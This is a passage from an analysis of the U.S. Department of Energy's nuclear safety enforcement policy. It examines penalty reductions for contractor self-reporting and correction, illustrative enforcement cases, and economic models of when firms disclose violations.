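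Corrective action can raise or lower the fine, but the reporting factor can only lower it. DOE penalizes failure to report mainly by citing more days of violation.

### Earning credit for discovery

According to DOE, self-identification is possibly the single most important factor in reducing a fine. To judge it, DOE considers how the contractor found the violation, how easy it was to find, how many earlier chances there were to find it, and how promptly and completely the contractor reported it.

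DOE says it will normally reduce the fine when a contractor finds a noncompliance through its own monitoring, even if the contractor could have found it earlier. Yet the next paragraph of the policy lists the age and number of earlier opportunities as factors DOE considers. These passages are consistent if a missed opportunity reduces the credit without ruling it out. A contractor whose audit finds a violation that three earlier audits missed would then still get some credit, though perhaps less than the full 50 percent, since the policy leaves that decision to DOE.

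DOE will normally refuse a reduction for self-identification if it had to intervene significantly to get the contractor to report. A passing question from a local DOE official might not count as significant intervention, but repeated requests to look at the fan records probably would. Without this limit, a contractor could wait until DOE was about to discover the problem and then report it as its own finding.

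The contractor also gets no reporting credit if it does not promptly report a violation after discovering it. Even a good report earns no credit if the contractor fails to take the immediate steps needed to restore compliance or make the facility safe.

DOE may reduce the fine or drop the case if its own staff directed the contractor to act, or not to act, in a way that broke a rule. This applies only if the contractor relied on the direction and someone put it in writing at the time. A shortage of money alone is not a mitigating factor. A contractor that cannot afford to comply must seek an exemption or work with DOE to change, limit or stop the activity.

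### The 1997 amendment

DOE added much of this detail in 1997, four years after it published the original policy. That policy already offered a reduction for finding and reporting a violation, but contractors had come to expect large reductions, or no fine at all, simply for reporting noncompliances, according to DOE's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities; General Statement of Enforcement Policy* (1997). DOE wanted them to look for problems before an accident and to make lasting corrections.

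The amendment therefore added a paragraph on self-identification, which also let contractors track lesser noncompliances in their own systems. Another new paragraph covered self-disclosing events, which are accidents or incidents that reveal a noncompliance without the contractor looking for it. DOE reasoned that the contractor's initiative doesn't bring these noncompliances to light, so reporting them promptly afterward generally doesn't count as self-identification.

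The amendment also changed the base penalties, which had depended on both the severity of the violation and the type of nuclear facility. DOE thought this gave too little weight to workers, who could be badly hurt at a site that posed little danger to the public. It removed the five facility categories and based the penalties on severity alone. It also cut the base penalty for Level III violations from 20 percent of the maximum to 10 percent, to encourage contractors to take responsibility for small problems.

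### When an accident reveals the violation

A contractor involved in a self-disclosing event can still earn reporting credit in some cases. DOE's main test is whether the contractor "reasonably could have detected" at least one of the violations behind the accident beforehand. It lists several kinds of opportunity to do so:

- earlier notices of possible problems, such as a supplier's report of faulty equipment or a DOE publication on an accident elsewhere;
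- ordinary surveillance, quality assurance assessments and tests after maintenance;
- trends in readings that anyone could easily observe;
- safety concerns that employees or DOE staff had noticed.

The policy gives the example of an unclear radiation work permit, the document that tells workers what protection they need for a job. Because the permit is unclear, a worker uses protective clothing incorrectly, and radioactive contamination enters the worker's body. The contractor investigates and finds that the permit was one of the root causes. DOE could still refuse any credit for self-identification, because the accident had already revealed the problem with the permit. An independent assessment, or a worker or supervisor who questioned the instructions, could have found it before the accident.

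DOE contrasts this with a contractor whose procedures were adequate and whose staff generally followed them. If a single lapse in procedure caused an event, DOE might conclude that the contractor could not reasonably have found the lapse beforehand, and might reduce the fine.

The same standard would apply if the fans in the plutonium building failed and contaminated a corridor. If an overdue test would have revealed a worn part, the contractor would have trouble arguing that it could not have known about the problem, since its records would show the missed test. If every test was done on time and a new part broke without warning, the contractor would have a stronger case. There might not be a violation at all, because DOE doesn't ordinarily cite contractors for equipment failures that reasonable maintenance and quality checks could not have prevented.

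Hindsight makes this test hard to apply. Once investigators know which instruction led to an accident, they can usually name an audit or a conversation that might have caught it. The word "reasonably" is meant to keep contractors from losing credit every time this happens, but DOE does not say how likely the discovery had to be. A contractor with thousands of work permits might reasonably have missed a bad one, yet DOE's example suggests it could still lose the credit. The outcome is easier to predict when someone had given a specific warning than when the only missed opportunity was a general audit.

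### Credit for corrective action

A contractor that loses its reporting credit can still halve the fine through corrective action. DOE considers how soon the contractor started correcting the problem, how much initiative it showed, and whether it dealt with the general area of concern or only the specific violation. Replacing the unclear work permit would be a narrow correction, while finding out how it passed review and checking other permits that went through the same process would be a broader one.

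A broad search could expose the contractor to more fines, so DOE offers some protection. If DOE has already begun enforcement over a Level II or III violation, and the contractor's corrective work then uncovers further examples with the same root cause, DOE may choose not to bring another action. It considers whether the contractor acted promptly, corrected the problem comprehensively and reported the matter. The protection is weaker if the new examples make the problem substantially more serious.

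DOE has a similar rule for old problems, such as a mistake in a building's design. It may decline to propose a fine if routine checks were unlikely to find the problem, the contractor found it through a formal program with a defined scope and timetable, and comprehensive correction is finished or well underway. This rewards contractors for looking for problems beyond their normal duties.

DOE may also waive the fine without applying the adjustments. The conditions resemble those for declining to pursue a case, and the contractor must have reported the violation before DOE learned of it. DOE can still issue a notice of violation when it waives the fine.

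### Willful violations and concealment

DOE intends to use its full legal authority in cases that involve willfulness, repeated poor performance in an area of concern, a serious breakdown in management controls, or flagrant violations that DOE itself discovers. The policy does not rule out credit in these cases, but contractors have little reason to expect it.

Daily penalties can increase a fine far more than a poor correction can. DOE may count each day as a separate violation if a contractor knew or should have known about a violation and had the opportunity to report and correct it, but failed to do so. A Level II violation left unreported and uncorrected for 30 days could cost $3.93 million at the base rate. With full credit for prompt reporting, the fine for one day would have been $65,500, and with an excellent correction as well, there would have been no fine.

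The rule covers violations that the contractor should have known about, so a contractor cannot protect itself by avoiding audits. But DOE can choose whether to charge for every day of a violation, and the prospect of a multimillion-dollar fine depends on that choice.

Failing to make a required report can itself be a violation. DOE bases the violation's severity on the importance of the matter the contractor should have reported. It normally cites a contractor for not reporting an event or condition only if the contractor knew, or should have known, about it.

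### Mid-America Conversion Services

A case in Ohio shows how a contractor can find a violation within a day and still receive no credit. Mid-America Conversion Services (MCS) runs a plant at Portsmouth that converts depleted uranium hexafluoride, a leftover from uranium enrichment, into a more stable form. In September 2021 its workers used an overhead crane that was past its inspection date. MCS had scheduled the inspections for a Wednesday morning, before several jobs that needed the crane that night. Managers then moved the jobs up to Monday night but not the inspections. The work involved multiple lifts of 2,000 to 14,500 kilograms.

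MCS discovered the mistake the next day. It investigated and blamed workers for not following procedures that would have stopped them from using the crane. DOE later investigated allegations of wider safety problems at the plant between 2019 and 2022, and included the crane mistake in that case.

DOE also found that too few qualified workers were present during at least five transfers of hydrofluoric acid, a corrosive liquid the plant produces. During one transfer, nobody in the field had the required qualifications. In a separate incident, DOE's local office found that a maintenance supervisor had not completed his qualifications.

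The Department of Energy (2024) proposed a fine of $382,500 that February, for three Level II violations at $127,500 each. The violations concerned management processes, training and qualification, and how MCS identified and corrected problems. DOE gave no credit because, it said, MCS had not acknowledged these deficiencies, analyzed their causes or corrected them. MCS contested all three violations, arguing that the crane incident was isolated, that nobody had been hurt, and that MCS deserved credit for finding the error promptly and acting on it.

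DOE rejected these arguments nearly 21 months later, in its *Final Notice of Violation* (2026). It accepted that MCS had promptly found the overdue crane, but refused the reporting credit because the overdue crane was a "symptom" of violations that MCS had not found, namely the failures in planning and supervision that let the work go ahead. DOE also rejected the claim that the incident was isolated, because a whole team, including managers, had failed to prevent it. A Level II rating did not require harm to workers or the public.

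DOE had good reason to refuse the corrective-action credit. MCS had revised a checklist to require workers to tag out (mark as not for use) a crane whose inspection was overdue, but the workers had ignored that same checklist. In its own fact-finding, MCS had already traced the mistake to the managers who moved the jobs forward, and called it an oversight. The formal analysis of causes omitted this and focused on the people who failed to catch the mistake.

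DOE's refusal to give reporting credit is harder to assess. If contractors could halve their fines by reporting only the visible error, they would have less reason to look for the management failure behind it. But DOE can describe almost any incident as a failure of management processes, and it does so after the contractor has reported. A contractor that reports exactly what went wrong may learn years later that DOE defines the violation differently. MCS had a weak case because it never accepted the broader problem, but another contractor could have trouble knowing how far to look.

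DOE lowered MCS's proposed fine by grouping the 11 examples of failures in the preliminary notice into three violations. It also charged the base amount only once for the understaffed acid transfers, although they happened at least five times. If DOE had charged all 11 examples as separate Level II violations, the proposed fine would have been $1,402,500. Some examples might not have merited Level II on their own, but the comparison shows that grouping can reduce a fine by more than mitigation credit does.

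The final fine was $393,000, or $10,500 more than DOE had first proposed. The increase came from the higher maximum that took effect while DOE was considering MCS's reply, not from any new violations.

### Mitigation in other cases

A case at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which processes enriched uranium, ended without a fine for reasons other than good reporting by the contractor. In April 2023, workers for Consolidated Nuclear Security were demolishing an old machine when they drained liquid containing fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, into a five-gallon bucket. The approved containers were narrow bottles, because a container's shape affects whether a chain reaction can start. A worker twice asked for the job to stop. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2024), supervisors wrongly replied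 that the material was not fissile, and then that the right people had been called.

NNSA charged the contractor with one Level I violation for failing to recognize and correct the dangerous conditions, including the way it handled the worker's concerns, and six Level II violations for failures such as inadequate training, poor instructions and the use of the bucket. Before any reduction, the penalties at the amounts then in force were $255,000 for the Level I violation and $765,000 for the six Level II violations, a total of $1,020,000. NNSA gave this same figure as its calculation "in consideration of the mitigating factors", so it evidently gave no credit for reporting or correction.

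NNSA then proposed no civil penalty because it had already withheld $1,056,544 of the contractor's award fee over the same event. Under the general policy, DOE bases fines on the circumstances of each case, regardless of decisions about fees, but NNSA described the waiver as enforcement discretion. A notice of violation that proposes no fine may therefore mean that the contractor paid in another way.

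EHS Today's *DOE Cites Kaiser-Hill Co. for Nuclear Safety Rule Violations* describes an older case with a partial reduction. DOE proposed fines totaling $522,500 and gave credit on only one violation, for comprehensive and timely corrective action. It refused credit on each of the others because the contractor had identified the problems incompletely, failed to report them or corrected them ineffectively. The case shows that DOE can judge credit separately for each violation, so one good correction does not reduce the whole fine.

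None of these three nuclear safety cases includes a reduction for reporting. The clearest recent reduction comes from DOE's security program. Under the enforcement policy in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), DOE also aims to reward timely self-identification and prompt, complete reporting in that program. In a preliminary notice of violation, NNSA proposed a fine of $196,350 against Mission Support and Test Services for mishandling classified information at its Special Technologies Laboratory in California. The Santa Barbara Independent reported one Level I violation, two at Level II and one at Level III.

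Security violations have their own base penalties of $187,000 for Level I, $93,500 for Level II and $18,700 for Level III. Charging one day for each of the four violations would total $392,700, and the proposed fine is exactly half of that. The simplest explanation is that NNSA halved the penalty for every violation. But it could have reached the same total by charging the Level I penalty in full, waiving both Level II penalties and halving the Level III penalty.

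The total also doesn't show why NNSA reduced the fine. The newspaper mentioned credit for corrective action. According to a Department of Energy letter (2025) about what appears to be the same incident, the contractor discovered in March 2024 that someone had processed classified information on unapproved computer systems, and it reported closure of the incident in DOE's security database that August. The contractor might therefore have earned credit for finding and reporting the problem, for correcting it, or for both. NNSA substantially reduced the fine in a case that included a violation at the highest severity level.

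## Why a lower fine can bring violations to light, and when it fails

A contractor that reports a violation gives DOE the evidence to fine it. If it stays quiet, DOE may never find out. Reporting means accepting a certain fine instead of risking a larger one, so a lower fine will persuade the contractor to report only if the reduction is large enough to make up for losing the chance of paying nothing.

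Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, calculated how large the reduction has to be. In their model, people choose whether to do something that benefits them but harms others, and a regulator examines some of them at random. If these are firms, the fine is $1 million and the regulator examines one firm in ten, a firm that breaks the rule and keeps quiet will pay $100,000 on average. If the regulator offers to accept $99,000 from any firm that comes forward, a firm that reports will pay slightly less than that average.

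The offer has almost no effect on how many firms break the rule. A firm that would gain $150,000 from breaking it does so with or without the offer, and a firm that would gain $50,000 complies either way. But the regulator no longer has to examine the firms that report. If 20 out of 100 firms break the rule and report it, the regulator examines one in ten of the other 80, so it does eight examinations instead of ten. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger fine.

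The lower the chance of detection, the larger the reduction has to be. When the regulator catches one violator in ten, it has to take at least 90 percent off the fine. Kaplow and Shavell thought real reductions were often too small to bring people forward.

DOE's reporting credit alone would often be too small as well. At Level II, the middle severity level, full reporting credit lowers a one-day fine from $131,000 to $65,500. If the contractor's corrective action neither lowers nor raises the fine, reporting saves money on average only if DOE has more than a 50 percent chance of discovering the violation itself. Reporting becomes more attractive because a contractor that also corrects the problem very well can owe nothing, while one that conceals a violation risks a separate fine for each day. If concealment would bring 30 daily fines, totaling $3.93 million, reporting and paying $65,500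 costs less on average even when the chance of discovery is only 2 percent.

Reporting can also lead to earlier repairs. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, pointed out that firms that don't report pay for a costly cleanup only when an enforcement authority catches them. For DOE, earlier repair may be worth more than the saving on investigations, because a nuclear hazard can injure someone until it is fixed.

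### The condition for telling

A fine is only part of what a contractor stands to lose. Reporting pays if

R + L ≤ p(F + L′)

R is the fine after reporting, F is the fine if DOE discovers the violation itself, and p is the chance that it does. L and L′ are the other losses that follow reporting and discovery, respectively. They include contract fees, staff time, reputation and, for an AI developer, perhaps permission to release a product.

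The ten-day Level II fine calculated earlier was $1,965,000 for a contractor that earned no reporting credit and corrected the problem poorly. Suppose reporting would reduce that fine to zero, DOE has a 10 percent chance of finding the violation, and discovery would have no collateral cost. Silence then costs 0.1 × $1,965,000, or $196,500, on average, so reporting saves money only if L is below that amount. A contractor that expects to lose $300,000 of its fee by reporting would save money by staying silent, even though DOE would waive the whole fine if it reported.

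Discovery would usually reduce the contractor's fee and damage its reputation too, so setting L′ at zero makes silence look more attractive than it is. But a contractor that reports is certain to bear L, while one that stays silent has only a one-in-ten chance of bearing L′, so L′ would have to be ten times as large as L to offset it completely. If the two are equal, the limit on L rises only to about $218,000.

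The Office of Enforcement can waive a fine, but it has less control over L. DOE notes in its process overview that it owns or leases the sites where contractors work and has several ways besides enforcement to make them work safely. Because DOE decides award fees separately from fines, a contractor could owe no fine and still lose part of its award fee over the violation it reported.

The contractor also has to estimate p. Discovery is more likely when a dozen technicians know about a missed test than when a single auditor does. Kaplow and Shavell recommended a large reduction when the authorities have little evidence and a small one when they already have a lot. DOE follows the same principle when it refuses credit to a contractor that reports only after significant pressure from DOE. DOE also considers how easily the contractor could have found the problem, which is different from how likely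 the authorities were to find it. Engineers may have been able to find a faulty calculation easily, while an outside inspector had almost no chance of noticing it. The theory calls for a large reduction in that case, but DOE might offer a small one.

A contractor can also fix the problem and tell nobody. Repair can remove the visible signs of a violation, and if it lowers the chance of discovery to 1 percent, the expected fine in the example falls to $19,650. It could fall further, because a good correction would also reduce F. An unreported repair protects the people at that site, but DOE cannot check the work or warn other sites.

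### The condition for looking

A contractor can report only what it knows, and finding out costs money. Suppose an audit costs a, and there is a chance q that a violation exists. The audit will find any violation that does, and the contractor will report it. Without the audit, the contractor expects to pay qpF in fines. With it, the contractor pays a for the audit and expects to pay qR in fines. Ignoring collateral costs, the audit therefore pays if

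a ≤ q(pF − R)

If q is 0.2 and the other figures are unchanged, the limit is 0.2 × $196,500, or $39,300. A contractor that would willingly report this violation still has no financial reason to spend $60,000 looking for it. DOE may see contractors reporting what they find and conclude that its reporting incentive is working, while many violations remain undiscovered because nobody has paid to look for them.

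Repair costs lower the limit further. Suppose the repair would cost $100,000 whether the contractor or DOE found the problem. If a violation exists, auditing raises the contractor's chance of paying for the repair from one in ten to certain, so the most it should spend on the audit falls to $21,300. This may affect DOE contractors less than ordinary companies, because DOE contractors can sometimes charge repairs to the government. The formula also leaves out the savings from preventing accidents or lost production, which can cover the cost of an audit.

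### How liability can punish monitoring

The condition for looking assumes that an audit doesn't change the chance that a violation is discovered. In practice, an audit can raise that chance, because it produces reports and emails and more employees learn about the problem. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, studied how this affects a company liable for its employees' crimes. Closer monitoring may prevent some crimes but also make the rest easier for the government to discover, so the company's total fines could rise. Arlen's solution was to make the fine depend on how much monitoring the company had done.

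Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, examined the same problem for companies that don't know whether they are breaking pollution rules. They described how the Coors Brewing Company conducted a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, found that beer spilled during production was causing illegal ethanol emissions, and disclosed the results. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations the state would never have known about without the review.

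Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that an ordinary fine cannot encourage a firm both to look for problems and to make the right repairs. In one of their examples, the regulator has a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation if the firm has investigated and a 15 percent chance if it hasn't. Suppose the violation causes $1 million of harm. With a fine of $3.33 million, a firm that has investigated expects to pay $1 million, the same as the harm, so it will make any repair that costs less. But a firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $500,000, so it has no reason to look for a problem that would cost $700,000 to fix, even though society would gain from the repair. If the repair would cost $1.5 million, the firm wouldn't make it even after finding the problem, so investigating would only double its expected fine.

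In principle, the solution is to charge more when a firm hasn't investigated. In this example, a fine of $6.67 million for that firm would make the expected fine $1 million in both cases. Regulators usually can't see how hard a firm has looked, however, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested three kinds of indirect evidence:

- **How the regulator found the violation.** Internal documents suggest that the firm had investigated, so the regulator charges less when they led to the discovery. With the example's probabilities, a fine of one and a third times the harm when there is a revealing document, and eight times the harm when there isn't, makes the expected fine equal to the harm either way. (The article gives the first figure as one-third, but the sums work only with one and a third.)
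- **Whether the firm disclosed it.** A firm that hasn't investigated has nothing it can prove, so a lower fine for verified disclosures rewards investigation.
- **Whether the firm would have fixed the problem.** The regulator charges extra for a harm that the firm would have repaired if it had known about it. Pfaff and Sanchirico called this "inverse negligence" because it turns the ordinary negligence rule around. Under that rule a firm that takes due care pays nothing. Here it still pays a fine based on the harm, and a firm that failed to look for a problem worth fixing pays more.

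### DOE's "should have been aware" standard

The daily penalties in DOE's enforcement policy, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), resemble this last proposal because they also apply to violations that the contractor should have known about. DOE doesn't need to estimate whether the contractor would have chosen to make the repair, because the rules already require the repair.

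The standard greatly affects the value of an audit. The $1,965,000 fine in the example covers ten days. If a contractor that didn't know about the violation could be fined for only one day, F would be $196,500 and the most it should spend on an audit would be $3,930. When DOE treats a contractor that should have known like one that did, that amount is again $39,300. A contractor that audits can also avoid the daily fines by reporting what it finds, so the records it creates are less of a risk to it.

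This answers much of the objection to punishing self-monitoring, at least for violations that ordinary checks would reveal. It works less well for unusual problems. If no reasonable audit would have found a design error from the 1970s, the contractor cannot be said to have ignored it. For these cases, DOE relies on its power to waive the fine when a formal search uncovers an old problem. This rewards contractors for searching without penalizing those that don't.

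Even when ordinary checks could find a violation, DOE fines a contractor that was unaware of it no more than one that knew and kept quiet. The unaware contractor may also be less likely to get caught, because it has produced no incriminating records. Ignorance can therefore still be cheaper than finding a problem and concealing it. It loses this advantage only if reporting the problem costs the contractor little enough, which again depends on R and L.

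### Whether forgiveness weakens deterrence

Under Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, people who report a violation pay slightly less than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent, so deterrence barely changes. DOE can waive the whole fine. If it always did, a contractor that was certain to find and report every violation would face no fines and might spend less on preventing violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that the legal scholar Dana made this argument in 1996 against granting companies immunity for violations found in environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, likewise favored keeping substantial residual liability, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. By that formula, a violation that causes $100,000 of harm and has a 10 percent chance of detection calls for a $1 million fine.

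A violation still costs the contractor money when the fine is forgiven. Under the theory, the combined cost of reporting in the example, R + L, should be just under $196,500. If the contractor would lose $190,000 in fees and staff time anyway, a fine of zero is about right. If it would lose only $20,000, a zero fine removes most of the deterrent.

DOE's policy on waiving fines also excludes willful violations and those that the contractor's correction of an earlier violation should have prevented. A contractor therefore can't deliberately skip a costly test, report itself and expect a waiver. After it reports a mistake once, it has to correct the cause or face a fine the next time.

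These exclusions deal well with deliberate violations but only partly with carelessness. A contractor that spends too little on training may break many different rules, none of them willfully, and each violation could be the first of its kind. The risk that an accident or a DOE inspector will reveal a violation first still deters such a contractor. If the contractor's own checks find 70 percent of its violations in time, the other 30 percent still carry the risk of a fine. On the earlier figures, the expected fine for each violation would be $58,950, compared with $196,500 if DOE forgave nothing. This weakens deterrence, but DOE gets earlier repairs in return.

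DOE could reduce that loss by imposing higher fines for violations that others discover, instead of restoring fines for those that contractors report. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, Dana also came to support this approach. DOE can already do this by citing more days of violation, but the fine for each day cannot exceed the legal maximum.

### Trivial reports

Encouraging reports can also produce too many. A regulator that accepts self-reports has to process every reported case, including those it would not have detected. Suppose an examination costs $20,000, processing a case costs $3,000, and the regulator would have examined one violator in ten. Each report then saves an average of $2,000 in examinations but adds $2,700 in processing, because nine times out of ten the regulator would have had no case to process. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that reporting might not be worthwhile for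 the least harmful acts. DOE's reporting thresholds fit this reasoning, since they keep small noncompliances in the contractor's own tracking system.

Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that firms could also disclose their milder violations in the hope that the regulator would look less closely for severe ones. Some firms that had not investigated at all might even invent moderate problems. A contractor that files frequent minor reports may seem transparent, and DOE counts transparency in a contractor's favor when deciding whether to pursue a violation. DOE limits this benefit by judging credit for each violation separately and requiring accurate information, but it can learn little from the number of reports about what a contractor has left out.

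DOE also runs the opposite risk of discouraging useful small reports. Because it can combine related minor noncompliances into one Level III violation, a contractor that audits thoroughly and records ten small lapses could look worse than one that audits hurriedly and records two.

### Uncertain credit

The calculations so far assume that the contractor knows R and F, but DOE's discretion leaves both uncertain. In training slides, DOE presents both discretion and mitigation as incentives, and adds that effective corrective action does not rule out enforcement.

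Suppose the contractor thinks a complete waiver and the full one-day base penalty of $131,000 are equally likely. Its expected fine after reporting is $65,500, and the highest collateral costs at which reporting is still worthwhile fall from $196,500 to $131,000. A cautious contractor might want a larger advantage before reporting, because it would be giving up a good chance of paying nothing and accepting a fine it can't predict.

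Uncertainty about daily penalties also weakens the incentive to report, because it lowers the expected fine for staying quiet. If the contractor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that DOE would charge all ten days, and otherwise expects a single day's fine of $196,500, F averages $550,200. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected fine for staying quiet is $55,020, compared with $65,500 for reporting. The contractor therefore does better by staying quiet, even if reporting has no collateral costs.

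DOE could address this by guaranteeing a minimum reduction for prompt reports of violations that are neither willful nor repeated, while keeping discretion over the rest. Contractors would then know the most they could owe, but DOE would be less able to punish one that reported promptly after being unusually careless.

### Managers and the firm

The contractor pays the fine, but a manager usually decides whether to report. Suppose that reporting would cost a manager a $30,000 bonus, and that he would lose his job, which is worth $200,000 to him, if DOE discovered the concealed violation while he still held it. If the chance of that is 4 percent, silence costs him $8,000 on average, so he will keep quiet even if reporting would save the contractor far more than his bonus. A manager who expects to move to another site soon has even less reason to report.

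Some of DOE's rules widen this gap. A senior manager's involvement can raise the severity of a violation, so the person with the most influence over a report may also be the one it would embarrass most. Mitigation credit reduces only civil penalties, but employees can face criminal prosecution for knowing and willful violations. A manager who has knowingly broken a rule therefore gains little from the credit the contractor might earn by disclosing the violation.

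Other employees can report a violation to DOE themselves, which makes staying silent riskier, and DOE prohibits retaliation against them. But when an employee files a retaliation complaint through an official procedure, the enforcement director waits for a final decision, including any appeals, before acting on the retaliation. This avoids conflicting decisions, but a worker may spend years in a dispute before DOE penalizes the contractor.

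A contractor can narrow the gap by applying the same principle to its own staff. Kaplow and Shavell noted that employers may treat workers who admit to drug use or petty theft more leniently than those they catch. A contractor could protect the bonus of a manager who promptly reports an honest mistake, and take away the bonus of one who conceals such a mistake. The manager in the example would then have a reason to report, because reporting would no longer cost him $30,000.

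## What the record shows

If credit for self-reporting works, Department of Energy (DOE) contractors should find more of their own violations, report them sooner and have fewer accidents. DOE's published figures mostly cover reporting. According to its *2000 Annual Report Price-Anderson Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program*, contractors filed 264 reports in the Noncompliance Tracking System (NTS) in 2000. The enforcement office also reviewed 627 issues that contractors had not reported there. DOE issued nine notices of violation and settled three cases by consent order. Penalties and settlement payments totaled $1,916,250.

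More than half of that money came from one case. DOE fined the operator of the Y-12 plant $1,045,000 for 19 violations, some connected with an explosion that injured 11 workers, and gave no credit. A year's total therefore depends heavily on whether it includes a case like this.

### Ten years of reports

DOE's annual reports give the following series:

| Year | NTS reports | Other issues DOE reviewed |
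|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 86 | 124 |
| 1997 | 139 | 243 |
| 1998 | 170 | 745 |
| 1999 | 229 | — |
| 2000 | 264 | 627 |
| 2001 | 236 | 469 |
| 2002 | 193 | 531 |
| 2003 | 224 | — |
| 2004 | 229 | — |
| 2005 | 222 | — |

Dashes mark years without a comparable count. The 1996 and 1998 figures for other issues are all the cases the Department of Energy (DOE) reviewed minus the NTS reports. DOE first counted 224 NTS reports for 2003, but gave the number as 216 in its next two annual reports. DOE rebuilt the database in 2005 to accept worker safety reports and began enforcing its worker safety rule in 2007, so totals after 2007 cover more than nuclear safety.

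NTS reports tripled between 1996 and 2000, then leveled off at roughly 190 to 240 a year. Penalties and settlement payments were more erratic. They rose from $117,500 in 1996 to $1,235,000 in 1998, and reached $2,695,000 in 2004 before falling to $1,409,250 in 2005. These amounts include fines that the Department of Energy (DOE) waived for exempt nonprofits. In 2001, DOE assessed $1,443,750 but waived $880,000, so contractors owed $563,750.

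Most reports led to no penalty. In 2005 DOE issued eight notices of violation and one consent order, or about one formal action for every 25 NTS reports. The true share of reports that led to action is uncertain, because one notice can cover several reports and some notices cover events from earlier years. DOE said it closed most cases because the violations had little safety significance and the contractors had responded well. It did not separate these reasons, so the figures can't show how many contractors avoided a fine because they had reported.

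The annual reports described a few successful disclosures. In 1999 and 2000, for example, the contractor at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico, reported weaknesses in its radiation protection program, its purchasing records and other areas. An internal audit had found the radiation protection problem. DOE took no formal action, citing the contractor's corrections and its continuing efforts to find and report problems.

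### Credit in the cases that ended in fines

The Department of Energy's *2005 Annual Report Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program* (2006) gives the reduction for every violation DOE cited that year:

| Reduction in the base penalty | Number of violations |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 25% | 7 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 75% | 2 |
| 100% | 0 |

Together these reductions took $453,750, or 26 percent, off penalties that would have totaled $1,738,000. The year before, DOE had reduced penalties by $330,000, or 11 percent, from a possible $3,025,000.

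Little of this reduction can be traced to reporting. The credits for reporting and corrective action are each limited to 50 percent, so only the two violations with a 75 percent reduction certainly earned some credit for reporting. The other reductions could have come from corrective action alone, which was the reason DOE gave for reductions in a case at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State. DOE also limited some reductions in advance. According to the Department of Energy's *2004 Annual Report Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program* (2005), a contractor that had failed to correct a known problem could get at most 25 percent off the penalty for that failure.

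The percentages understate the benefit of a good report because they leave out contractors that DOE never fined. A case at an Idaho test reactor comes closer to showing the effect of disclosure itself. In 1998 DOE cited the contractor there for two problems. Someone had disconnected a switch that would shut the reactor down in an earthquake, and operators had signed for safety checks that they could not have completed. The contractor promptly reported the disconnected switch and corrected the problem thoroughly, so DOE waived the whole $55,000 fine. A supervisor had doubts about the safety checks but didn't pass those doubts on, and the contractor did not promptly report the false records. DOE imposed the full $55,000 fine for those violations, according to its *1998 Annual Report Price-Anderson Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program* (1999).

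The comparison isn't perfect, since falsifying records is more deliberate than leaving a switch disconnected. But both problems had the same severity level and base penalty, and DOE based its explanation largely on how the contractor had handled each one.

### Who found the violations

Contractors do not discover every problem reported in the NTS. According to the Department of Energy's *1997 Annual Report Price-Anderson Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program* (1998), contractors identified the problem in 86 of the 139 NTS reports for 1997, or 62 percent. DOE or an event revealed it in the other 53.

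Contractors identified and reported only 86 of 382 noncompliances, or 23 percent, when the total includes the 243 cases they hadn't reported to the NTS. This figure understates how much contractors disclosed, because DOE found some of the 243 in occurrence reports that contractors had filed.

DOE's practice can make contractors look better at finding noncompliances than they are. In the late 1990s, if DOE staff or another outsider found a noncompliance, DOE preferred that they tell the contractor so that the contractor could report it. This made the contractor responsible for the correction, but it also added reports to the NTS that did not come from the contractor's checks.

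In 2004 the enforcement office set a goal of shifting contractors from reacting to accidents toward finding problems through their own assessments by the end of fiscal year 2008. A year later it was still dissatisfied with the "significant number of event-driven NTS reports" and worried that contractors were making little use of a guide to better assessments that their industry group had published about 18 months earlier.

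The contractor at the Fernald cleanup site in Ohio had an assessment program that found little. Over two years, the contractor completed 12 assessments of its radiation protection program, which produced two findings in total, one of them from a DOE representative's observation. The contractor's own deficiency reports recorded repeated violations of radiation work permits, but nobody recognized the pattern until DOE's reviewers read the reports together in 2005.

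### Signs that incentives affected the search

In 2000, several contractors were worried about legacy contamination, which is radioactive material left by earlier operations. They argued that the contractor that had caused it should be responsible, and suggested they might avoid discovering it if DOE held them accountable for its care.

DOE replied that its rules applied regardless of who had caused the contamination. But it would generally not pursue a contractor that had an effective survey program, responded properly to what it found and could not reasonably have found the contamination earlier. The contractors' argument shows that they saw the connection between liability and the decision to look for contamination, and DOE took it seriously enough to issue guidance. But the argument was partly a bargaining position and doesn't prove that anyone stopped surveying.

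DOE had already tried a temporary amnesty. In 1998, after finding weaknesses in how several sites measured radioactive material inside workers' bodies, it gave all contractors 120 days to review their programs. DOE would not take enforcement action against those that did a thorough review, reported the significant deficiencies and corrected them within a reasonable time. It later circulated a list of the deficiencies contractors had found.

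NTS reports rose by 59 in 1999, the largest annual increase in the series. The amnesty that ended that April may have contributed, but many other things were changing at the same time. Argonne National Laboratory did not report serious deficiencies until December 1999, and DOE found that the laboratory had not completed the required review within the amnesty period. DOE still took no formal action, because the laboratory was already making broad changes after a separate notice of violation.

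### GAO's review

GAO reviewed the program from November 1998 to May 1999, when it was three years old. Its report, *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999), examined which rules DOE could enforce, which facilities those rules covered, how DOE had enforced them and whether the nonprofit exemption, which the report challenged, was still necessary.

GAO found that the program's enforcement office was relatively independent of the managers who ran the sites, based its decisions on evidence, checked that contractors had made their corrections and published the results. But GAO drew these conclusions from the program's design, records and officials, and did not test whether contractors were reporting the violations they knew about. It noted that the level of self-reporting might vary between sites.

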